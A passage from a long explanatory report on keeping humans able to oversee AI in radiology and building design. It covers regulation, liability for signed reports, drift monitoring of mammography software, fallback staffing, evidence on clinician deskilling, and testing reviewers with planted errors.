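The rules for imaging depend on the country and sometimes on the type of scan. In the United States, the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Mitchell Katz said New York State would have to change its rules before AI could read mammograms alone, but changing the state rules would probably not be enough.

Great Britain regulates the evaluation of images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. The official *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* says software may support the evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* tells developers in England that only trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation. The guidance is not binding, and a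 court would ultimately decide what the regulations mean.

Under these rules, an employer can authorise anyone with adequate training to act as an operator, so a hospital can let radiographers as well as radiologists report some X-rays. The rules exist to control radiation doses, so they don't cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. They could therefore bar AI from clearing a simple chest X-ray on its own but wouldn't apply to a complicated brain MRI.

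The British regulations also give the employer duties that it can't delegate. It must have written procedures, define what each operator may do and ensure that operators are trained. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* adds that the equipment requirements now cover software that helps an operator evaluate images. If a hospital bought unsuitable software and never trained its staff to use it, an inspector could investigate the hospital as well as the person who signed the report.

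Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the output, and the article mentions automation bias. It doesn't require a person to check every output. A screening programme could in principle comply by monitoring cleared mammograms as a group, which is how Vara's autonomous certificate is meant to work. National rules such as Germany's can still require radiologists to read each mammogram.

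Those duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review. The law firm Cooley reports that the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and is neither draft nor final guidance. It also doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. Comments closed on October 19.

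*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by what the software does and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It lists four levels of activity. The imaging examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains what a lung nodule is |
| Directs an action | Recommends a follow-up CT scan |
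| Takes an action under professional supervision | Orders the CT scan after a radiologist approves it |
| Fully autonomous | Orders the CT scan, or decides that none is needed, without anyone's approval |

A wrong decision about a nodule could delay cancer treatment, so the last example would rank high on both measures. Software that autonomously chose the order of images on a radiologist's screen would be just as independent but much less dangerous. The FDA might also want tighter controls on software for patients, who are less able than clinicians to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

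The FDA is considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, to decide whether a device is ready for sale. The manufacturer would first test the software on standard sets of questions and cases, then in clinical conditions, for example by running it in a hospital without letting its output affect patients. Lenz points out that manufacturers already do comparable tests under other names. She also thinks the FDA should first explain how manufacturers should set pass marks for software whose answers vary.

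Software that passed such an assessment wouldn't thereby have its report on any particular patient verified. A doctor who passes a qualifying exam also becomes personally responsible for later mistakes, but software can't take on that responsibility.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In April, the FDA had cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software from review. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it.

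*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the levels relate to the agency's existing device classes. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar discussion paper in 2019, the FDA took years to issue its main guidance on AI devices, and in the meantime it made policy through decisions on individual products. The first device that the FDA allows to report scans on its own could therefore set the standard before any guidance exists.

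The FDA says the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplies the underlying model. The supplier could update its model and change the device's behaviour, so the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect such updates. A radiologist who signs the device's draft reports may not know that the model has changed.

### What a mandatory signature protects

A required signature gives the public a named person who can lose a licence and so has a reason to refuse a design that looks wrong, even if the client wants to start building. A licensed professional may also carry insurance, which gives an injured patient or building owner a better chance of compensation than if they had to prove a fault in the software. The signer can also be questioned about the work. North Carolina requires engineers in responsible charge to be able to answer questions about their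 decisions, so a plan reviewer who doubts a beam can ask why it is that size.

Only the first of these benefits depends much on whether the signer can find errors. Compensation, for example, helps a patient only after a cancer has been missed. In the earlier example of 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, very experienced reviewers missed 272, and each of those would carry a doctor's signature.

Some errors are impossible for any signer to detect. If accelerated MRI reconstruction has erased a small lesion, a radiologist cannot find it in the image. Holding the radiologist responsible would punish someone who did nothing wrong, and it could make patients less safe, because a hospital or software company that expects the signer to take the blame has less reason to test the reconstruction properly.

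Too little time can have the same effect. In the NV-Reason-CT study, radiologists took about 13 minutes to read and report a CT scan with an AI draft. At that speed, a radiologist could finish 36 scans in eight hours. If the hospital scheduled 60, each would get eight minutes, and the radiologist would have to check less thoroughly or refuse to sign.

The law on liability for AI is still unsettled. Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns of uncertainty about civil liability, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* calls for a national deliberation on medical liability in the UK. One reasonable principle would be to hold each party responsible for the errors it is best placed to prevent. A radiologist can see that a draft report puts a nodule in the wrong lung. Only the manufacturer or the hospital is likely to notice that the software has missed more nodules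 since its last update, because the pattern appears only across thousands of scans. One risk of this principle is that a radiologist who expects the manufacturer to pay may check less carefully.

### Time, information and authority

The best reply to the objection is to keep the signature but require employers to give the signer the means to do the check. Several existing rules contain parts of this. North Carolina expects engineers to have the authority to change, reject or approve the work. A later reviewer could learn from British Columbia's records which version of the software produced a design and what data went into it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary training, authority and support.

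A radiologist would need information such as the original images, earlier scans, and whether AI reconstructed any of the images. An architect would need information such as the client's brief and the assumptions behind the design. Authority means that the radiologist can order a conventional scan, or the architect can stop a permit application, without their employer penalising them for the delay.

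None of the rules described here sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of outputs per day, although time is the easiest of the three to take away. A fixed number of minutes would be a poor rule because a wrist X-ray takes less time to read than an abdominal CT. A hospital could instead time careful readings of each type of scan and schedule no more than a radiologist can complete at that pace. For the CT scans in the example, the limit would be 36 a day, and the other 24 would have to wait or go to someone else.

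That is the proposal's main drawback, and it is worst where experts are scarcest. A hospital with too few radiologists could limit what the signature covers. Where the law allows software to assess bones alone, a report could state that a radiologist had checked the lungs and that only software had assessed the bones. The patient's doctor would then know which findings no radiologist had checked. If a radiologist instead signed the whole report after a hurried look, the doctor wouldn't know which findings had gone unchecked.

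## Monitoring outputs that no expert reads

Hospitals usually learn of an AI system's mistakes from radiologists who disagree with it. They lose that check when the software reports an X-ray as normal and nobody opens the image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a department can then no longer audit differences between AI and radiologist reports. They also think staff report too few incidents involving medical devices for a hospital to rely on those reports. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. Experts would then spend their time on these samples and on alarms from automatic monitoring.

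### What can change after approval

A system can become less accurate after approval even if nobody alters it, because the scans it receives change. Researchers call this drift. Breast-screening software flags a mammogram as suspicious when its score reaches a threshold called the operating point, and the right threshold can depend on the machine that took the image.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. They used the same threshold for all three, then chose the best threshold for each type.

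| Machine | Mammograms flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The software gave images from the Philips machine lower scores, so 12 of the 35 cancers fell below the shared threshold. Radiologists had found 33 of the 35. A separate threshold helped, but Blum and colleagues still suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI. The real gap could be larger or smaller, since there were only 35 cancers and the researchers chose the thresholds using the same mammograms.

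Updating a mammography machine's software can have a similar effect. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* used Scottish mammograms from 2016 to 2019. The AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before a software update and 24% to 39% after it. The AI hadn't changed, and the human readers' accuracy didn't fall. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found several versions of one manufacturer's software in use in the UK at once, so a single national threshold might not suit every clinic.

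Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found drift in a trial run of Google's software at 12 London sites. The software ran in the background without affecting care, using thresholds based on mammograms from about 2016. By late 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the thresholds, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. It still separated cancers from healthy cases as well as before, so the thresholds caused most of the problem.

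Radiologists soon notice when software flags too many mammograms, because their worklists grow. Scores that are too low, as on the Philips machine, are more dangerous in a programme where software clears mammograms, because the first visible effect is a shorter worklist.

The patients can change too. Several European programmes are extending screening to other age groups, which Vara lists as a possible cause of drift. If a disease becomes more common, the AI misses more cases even if its miss rate stays the same. In the earlier example, it cleared 14 of 700 cancers, so it would clear 20 of 1,000.

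Finally, the manufacturer may update the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* scored the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations with two versions of Transpara. The low-risk group, which the Córdoba trial treated as normal, contained 93 cancers with the old version and 77 with the new one. Cancers that radiologists had found at screening fell from 32 to 10, but interval cancers rose from 61 to 67. A programme that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

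Some failures are purely technical. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms it developed itself. One stopped running because the description of a series of MRI images had changed and the routing software no longer recognised them. Another, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on large images from new CT scanners. Each crash looked like a separate problem until the team compared them in an annual review. In both cases, staff could see that a result was missing, but they would have no such sign if an algorithm wrongly reported a scan as normal.

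### Vara's ATMON

ATMON is the monitoring system behind Vara's certificate. According to Vara, it sets and monitors the operating point at each site, and tracks mammography hardware changes, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any signal moves outside its limits, ATMON automatically returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

The Swiss results support setting the operating point separately for each site. Daily signals should also catch a change as large as the one in Scotland within days. But neither of Vara's two announcements states the limits or reports how reliably ATMON detects a fall in accuracy. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019. For most of that time, it could compare the AI's results with those of radiologists who read the same mammograms. Autonomous clearance removes this comparison for the cases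 it clears.

The detection rate is a weak substitute. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 will find about 13 a month, but chance alone could easily produce 7 one month and 20 the next. If the AI began missing one more cancer every month, the average would fall from 13 to 12, and nobody could distinguish that drop from chance for a long time. A woman whose cancer it missed might find a lump a year later or learn of the cancer at her next screening.

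Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that monitors AI without knowing the correct diagnoses. It ran two commercial AI products on 1,462 past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. For each type of finding, the system added up small departures from the expected rate and signalled a change when the total crossed a limit. At one site, it did so for four types of finding. Some of these signals may have been false alarms, since the researchers ran many such tests without correcting for their number, and the study didn't measure whether the AI had become less accurate. The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, so the other site's data were deleted before the researchers could extract them. Newton's Tree, which makes the system, employs some of the researchers.

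Draft reports are harder to monitor than scores because their wording varies and can include invented findings. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for drift that need few expert labels, but acknowledges that these tests don't yet cover generative AI.

### Who tracks the software

A hospital can't investigate drift unless it knows which version of the software it was using. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), UK rules have required hospitals since October 2024 to list any software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it. The College also runs a national registry of AI products, which a hospital can use to find others with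 the same tool. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a model can't display results to clinicians without a label giving its performance and when it was last revalidated.

*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that US radiology practices don't have to monitor their AI continuously. The American College of Radiology has launched Assess-AI to collect data on how AI products perform in practice, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

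Manufacturers also have monitoring duties but don't always meet them. *Navigating uncharted waters* reports that the Dutch health inspectorate found inadequate monitoring at all 13 medical device companies it visited in 2023 and 2024. Nearly half had no monitoring plan.

### How many cleared scans to re-read

Suppose radiologists re-read *n* randomly chosen scans that the AI has cleared and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, which is about

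3 / *n*.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, radiologists would have to re-read about 30,000 scans without finding an error. At the 39 seconds that radiologists in PRAIM spent on a mammogram tagged as normal, this would take 325 hours. The 30,000 figure assumes that they would recognise every missed cancer. If they recognised only half, they would need to re-read 60,000.

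Now suppose that a programme clears 20,000 scans a month and radiologists re-read 5% of them, or 1,000.

| True error rate | Errors among 20,000 cleared scans | Average number in the sample | Chance the sample contains any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 500 | 40 | 2 | 86% |

At an error rate of 1 in 5,000, most monthly samples would contain no errors. If the rate rose fivefold, more than a third would still contain none. Random re-reading can therefore detect a collapse in accuracy within a month or two, but a modest decline takes much longer. The programme would need 30 months to collect 30,000 re-readings, and would have to start again if the AI were updated during that time.

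Radiologists re-reading the sample may search less carefully if they know that the AI cleared every scan in it. The programme can avoid this by mixing the scans, unlabelled, into the ordinary worklist.

### Re-reading the least certain cases

Radiologists can find more errors in the same time by concentrating on scans that the AI only just cleared. In the Norwegian data, mammograms scored 7 by the newer version of Transpara made up 15% of the low-risk group but contained 32% of its cancers. A sample drawn only from these would contain about twice as many cancers as a random sample of the same size. With the older version, the gain would be smaller, because mammograms scored 7 made up 14% of the group and contained 20% of its cancers.

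But such a sample misses the AI's most confident mistakes. The older version gave the lowest possible score to 14 of the 93 cancers in the low-risk group.

Targeted sampling also distorts the error rate unless the programme corrects for it. Suppose radiologists re-read 500 of the 2,000 least certain scans and 500 of the other 18,000, and find one error, which is in the first group. The uncorrected rate is 1 in 1,000, but each re-reading in the first group represents only four scans, so a better estimate is 4 errors in 20,000 scans, or 1 in 5,000. The second group could still contain many errors, because 500 re-readings without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%, or 108 errors among the 18,000 scans.

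### Linking results to cancer registries

A cancer registry records the cancers diagnosed in a region. A screening programme can match these records with its list of cleared mammograms to follow every woman on the list, without asking radiologists to re-read a sample. At an error rate of 1 in 5,000, the programme in the example would clear 48 women with cancer a year. The 5% random sample would include two or three of them, while the registry should eventually show nearly all.

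The main problem is delay. If the programme follows women for two years, it will have cleared another 480,000 mammograms before it has complete results for the first month. Records may also be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found gaps in local data on interval cancers and had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system.

Experts still have to judge whether each cancer was visible on the original mammogram. UK reviewers classify about 20% of interval cancers as missed, according to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*. For chest X-rays, a hospital could find missed lung cancers through a cancer registry, but to find missed pneumonia it would have to look for patients who returned with worse symptoms.

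### Buildings

Daily statistics don't help much with buildings, because each firm designs only a few and faults can take years to appear. If a firm completed 40 AI-designed buildings in a year without a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be about 7%. If a roof joint took three winters to leak, the firm might have used the same joint on another 120 buildings by then.

Inspection during construction gives an earlier warning. The International Building Code requires inspections at set stages, including the foundations and the frame, and the builder must leave the work uncovered until an inspector approves it. At the community hall, someone could check that the waterproof layer turns up behind the wall's outer surface before the builder covers it. Correcting the joint then is much cheaper than opening the wall after a leak.

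An inspector mainly checks that the building matches the approved drawings, and is much less likely to catch a mistake in the drawings. If the AI sized a beam for half the real load and the builder installed that beam, the beam would probably pass inspection.

After people move in, the firm depends on reports of defects. Owners may not know that a damp patch has anything to do with the design, and firms may keep quiet for fear of being sued, so the firm can't work out an error rate from the number of reports. But if it has recorded which software version produced a detail and where else that detail was used, a single report can be enough for it to inspect the other buildings before they leak. Hospitals can rarely do the same, because finding one missed cancer doesn't identify the other patients whose cancers the AI missed. CROSS, a confidential reporting scheme for structural safety that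 began in the UK, publishes anonymised reports so that other firms can learn from them.

### Whether radiologists could take the work back

Returning a site to full reading protects patients only if enough radiologists are available. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that monitoring plans include a defined way to return to an earlier version or to work without AI. A screening programme can test in advance whether it has enough staff to work without AI.

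Suppose a programme screens 35,000 women a month. The AI clears 20,000 mammograms, and two radiologists read each of the other 15,000. At the reading speeds in PRAIM, this takes about 558 hours. Without the AI, two radiologists would also have to read each of the 20,000, adding 433 hours (78%). The increase would be similar for a programme that uses AI as a second reader. In the five UK screening services that Kelly and colleagues studied, readers would have had to do 76% more readings, including arbitration, without the AI than with it.

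If the radiologists could spare only 200 extra hours, they could double-read about 9,200 of the 20,000 mammograms. More than 10,000 women would still be waiting for a result at the end of the first month. Reading all 20,000 mammograms once would take 217 hours, which is nearly feasible, but Germany's rules require two radiologists to read each one.

Sites may also be unable to borrow radiologists from each other, because a faulty update could affect many sites at once. Vara says more than half of Germany's screening programme uses its software. German radiologists still read every mammogram, so the programme could manage without the AI today. It would lose that ability if it introduced clearance and cut reading hours to match.

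A programme could test its fallback by switching the AI off for a week each year and measuring how long women wait for their results. If it found that its radiologists had only 200 spare hours a month, it could limit the AI to clearing the 9,200 mammograms that they could take over.

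## Keeping enough people able to judge the work

A screening programme that switches its AI off needs radiologists who have time to take over and can still read mammograms well without help. They need the same skill while the AI is running, because a radiologist who couldn't find a small cancer alone is unlikely to notice that the software has missed it.

People may lack the skill to check AI's work for several reasons. Some may lose it because a machine now does the task, which is called deskilling. Trainees who use AI from their first day may never acquire it, which Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Trainees may also learn the machine's mistakes. If software keeps marking old scars as tumours and nobody corrects it, a trainee may start to mistake scars for tumours too. Practice may restore a lost skill, but someone who has learned mistakes needs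 correct answers from outside the software, such as biopsy results.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation* about people who supervised automated factories and aircraft. Designers automated the tasks they understood and left people the rest, including taking over when something went wrong. Operators need more skill than usual in an emergency, but their skills fade because they get little practice while the automation is running.

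Watching the machine doesn't keep people in practice either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Making operators keep a log helps little, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. By the same logic, a hospital might use AI for years without trouble and discover the problem only when the radiologists who trained without it retire. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

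The comparison with radiology is imperfect. A factory operator may have seconds to act, while a scan doesn't change as the radiologist thinks. Also, radiologists who correct AI drafts still look at scans all day. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to scans that AI clears alone, because nobody practises on those.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video.

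Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared about three months before the change with three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

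| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is that detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5) in the 1,443 examinations without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

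In the last two rows, doctors found adenomas more often with AI on than with it off, but they had done at least as well before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some earlier trials overestimated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

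### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational. Nobody randomly chose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so any other change that winter could have caused the drop.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because the heavier workload left them tired or rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't test this.

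The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the detection rate because older people have more adenomas. The share of men rose, which should have raised it. Zhou thinks the adjustments probably didn't remove every difference between the groups. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, as would happen if its three months before the AI arrived had been unusually good.

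Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), describes something similar as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other parts. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a new habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Budzyń and two co-authors, in a reply to the letter and to other critics, described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

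### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

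| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points. AI didn't improve their results while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention, which would have given it little chance to affect their skills. The inexperienced doctors' three phases were spread over about two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

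The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. If so, doctors at a hospital that lost its AI might perform worse for a few weeks and then recover.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' polyp detection without AI did not decline over three years in a hospital where they worked both with and without it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point to a more worrying result in the same data. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it, though there were only 47 invasive cancers in total. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura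 and colleagues respond in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference to finding them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. Radiologists may be affected in the same way, but colonoscopy also involves steering a camera, so we can't assume the results apply to reading scans.

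### What trainees learn from AI

Trainees often do better while AI is helping them. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a study in which trainees correctly diagnosed brain MRI scans 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it. That doesn't show whether they learned anything, because their accuracy might drop once the AI is taken away. A study of learning has to test them again without AI.

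In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight trainee radiologists to grade lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. With AI, the trainees made smaller errors and agreed with each other more, and they generally resisted the AI's larger mistakes. But the study didn't test whether they graded better without AI afterwards.

Studies that focused on learning have had mixed results:

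- In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 trainees learned to grade breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with AI later scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.
- *Learning from the machine* gave some of its eight trainees AI as a second reader for 200 chest X-rays and concluded that it was not an effective learning tool.
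- *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one study in which students became better at spotting hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases, and another in which students who practised on 15 chest X-rays gained nothing measurable.
- Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results in the later independent work of doctors who had first trained with AI. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain this.

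Hip fractures may be easier to learn because there is only one thing to look for, and those students also had more practice. Most of these studies are too small to settle whether AI teaches well.

Feedback from a teacher seems to help. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, trainees who used AI and then discussed the material with a teacher got the highest scores. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, trainees studied cases where software gave inconsistent answers about the same thyroid lump viewed from different angles. Their accuracy improved immediately, but four weeks later an advantage over the comparison group was no longer detectable. One course on AI's mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

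### Junior architects and engineers

There is much less evidence for building design. Junior staff have traditionally learned by drawing stairs, filling in door schedules and sizing beams, while a senior colleague corrected their work. AI can now do much of this work. If firms hire fewer juniors as a result, fewer people will be able to recognise a faulty AI-generated stair in ten or fifteen years. New architects take more than a decade to earn a licence, so a hiring gap now would be slow to repair.

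This is a plausible risk, but there is little evidence that it is happening. The layoffs at US architecture firms came during a slowdown in construction, so we can't conclude from them that AI is replacing junior staff. Candidates for a licence must document supervised experience, but they may not learn the same things from correcting AI drawings as from making drawings themselves. There is also no good evidence on whether students who use generative tools become better or worse at finding faults in a design.

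The nearest evidence comes from software engineering. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a later quiz about what they had learned, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users struggled most with finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs. A single task can't show what years of AI use would do, and writing code differs from designing a roof.

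The Sleipner platform shows why a firm might want to keep old skills. Its designers could replace the lost base without waiting for corrected software because they knew how to calculate forces by hand.

### Scheduled unaided reading and minimum volumes

Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift. The equivalent in radiology is a regular session of reading without AI. van de Sande and colleagues also recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, so that a hospital can see if unaided performance falls.

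Patients can still benefit from AI during these sessions if the radiologist records an answer first and then sees the AI's result before signing the report. Wu recommends this order for trainees. It may do little to prevent anchoring, but its purpose here is to give radiologists practice.

Unaided sessions provide practice but are a poor test of a reader's skill. The readers in the London study by Warren and colleagues read an average of 6,000 mammograms a year. If they read a tenth of those without AI, and 7 women in 1,000 had cancer, each reader would see about four cancers a year in those sessions, and missing one could easily be bad luck.

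Authorities can also require a minimum number of readings. Under US federal rules, doctors who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. Such a minimum would guarantee practice without AI only if authorities counted unaided readings separately.

The total can also be misleading. In the earlier example, AI cleared 60% of mammograms but only 2% of cancers. If the number of readers stayed the same, the average London reader's total would fall from 6,000 mammograms a year to 2,400, but the number from women with cancer would fall only from 42 to about 41. Readers would mostly lose practice at recognising healthy breasts, and might recall too many healthy women if they had to go back to reading every mammogram.

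### Planting errors in the worklist

Airport security staff rarely see a real bomb, so some airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software then tells the screener that the image was planted, and supervisors can see how many of these images each screener caught.

A radiology department could do the same with AI errors:

1. Choose past scans for which a biopsy or follow-up has established the correct answer, and remove the patients' names.
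2. Pair each scan with a wrong AI output, preferably a mistake that the software really made.
3. Put it in the ordinary worklist with a realistic medical history and earlier scans, so that it doesn't stand out.
4. Block the report from entering any patient's record, and show the radiologist the correct answer the same day.

In the earlier example, a radiologist who read 100 mammograms a day encountered one cancer missed by the software every five working weeks. Planting two such cases a week would raise that to 11 every five weeks, which should give the radiologist more reason to keep searching. A building department could also plant a set of drawings with a known violation, such as a concert hall with a second exit that is slightly too narrow.

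Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. A radiologist who distrusts the software may reject its correct answers. Telling radiologists afterwards which errors were planted, and how often the software really fails, should reduce this problem. Planted cases also take time away from patients, though two among 500 mammograms a week take little time.

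### Scoring a reviewer from 50 planted errors

A department that shows a radiologist two planted errors a week would need about six months to reach 50. The score is the share of those errors that the radiologist corrects. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate at each score.

| Errors caught out of 50 | Score | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
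| 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of them from one who catches nearly all, but not to rank two good reviewers, because the difference between catching 40 and catching 45 could be chance. To measure a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points, the department would need about 250 planted errors. It could reach that number sooner by combining the results of several radiologists, but that would measure the department instead of any one person.

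The type of error matters too. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are false marks and 25 are missed cancers. A radiologist who catches 24 of the false marks and 16 of the missed cancers scores 80% but overlooks 9 of the 25 cancers.

A reviewer who rejected every AI output would catch every error, so the department also has to count how many correct outputs each reviewer spoils. By the earlier formula, if 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors must spoil fewer than about 4% of the correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors. Fifty correct outputs are too few to test this, because a reviewer who spoiled three of them could have a true rate anywhere from 2% to 16%. The test needs several hundred, again from scans with established answers.

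### Learning by criticising AI's work

If AI produces most first drafts, trainees can learn partly by looking for faults in them. A senior architect could give a junior colleague an AI-generated plan of the community hall. The junior would list its faults, compare the list with the senior's, and redraw the part with the worst mistake. Redrawing matters because someone who has tried to fit a second exit into a plan understands why the AI left it out. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

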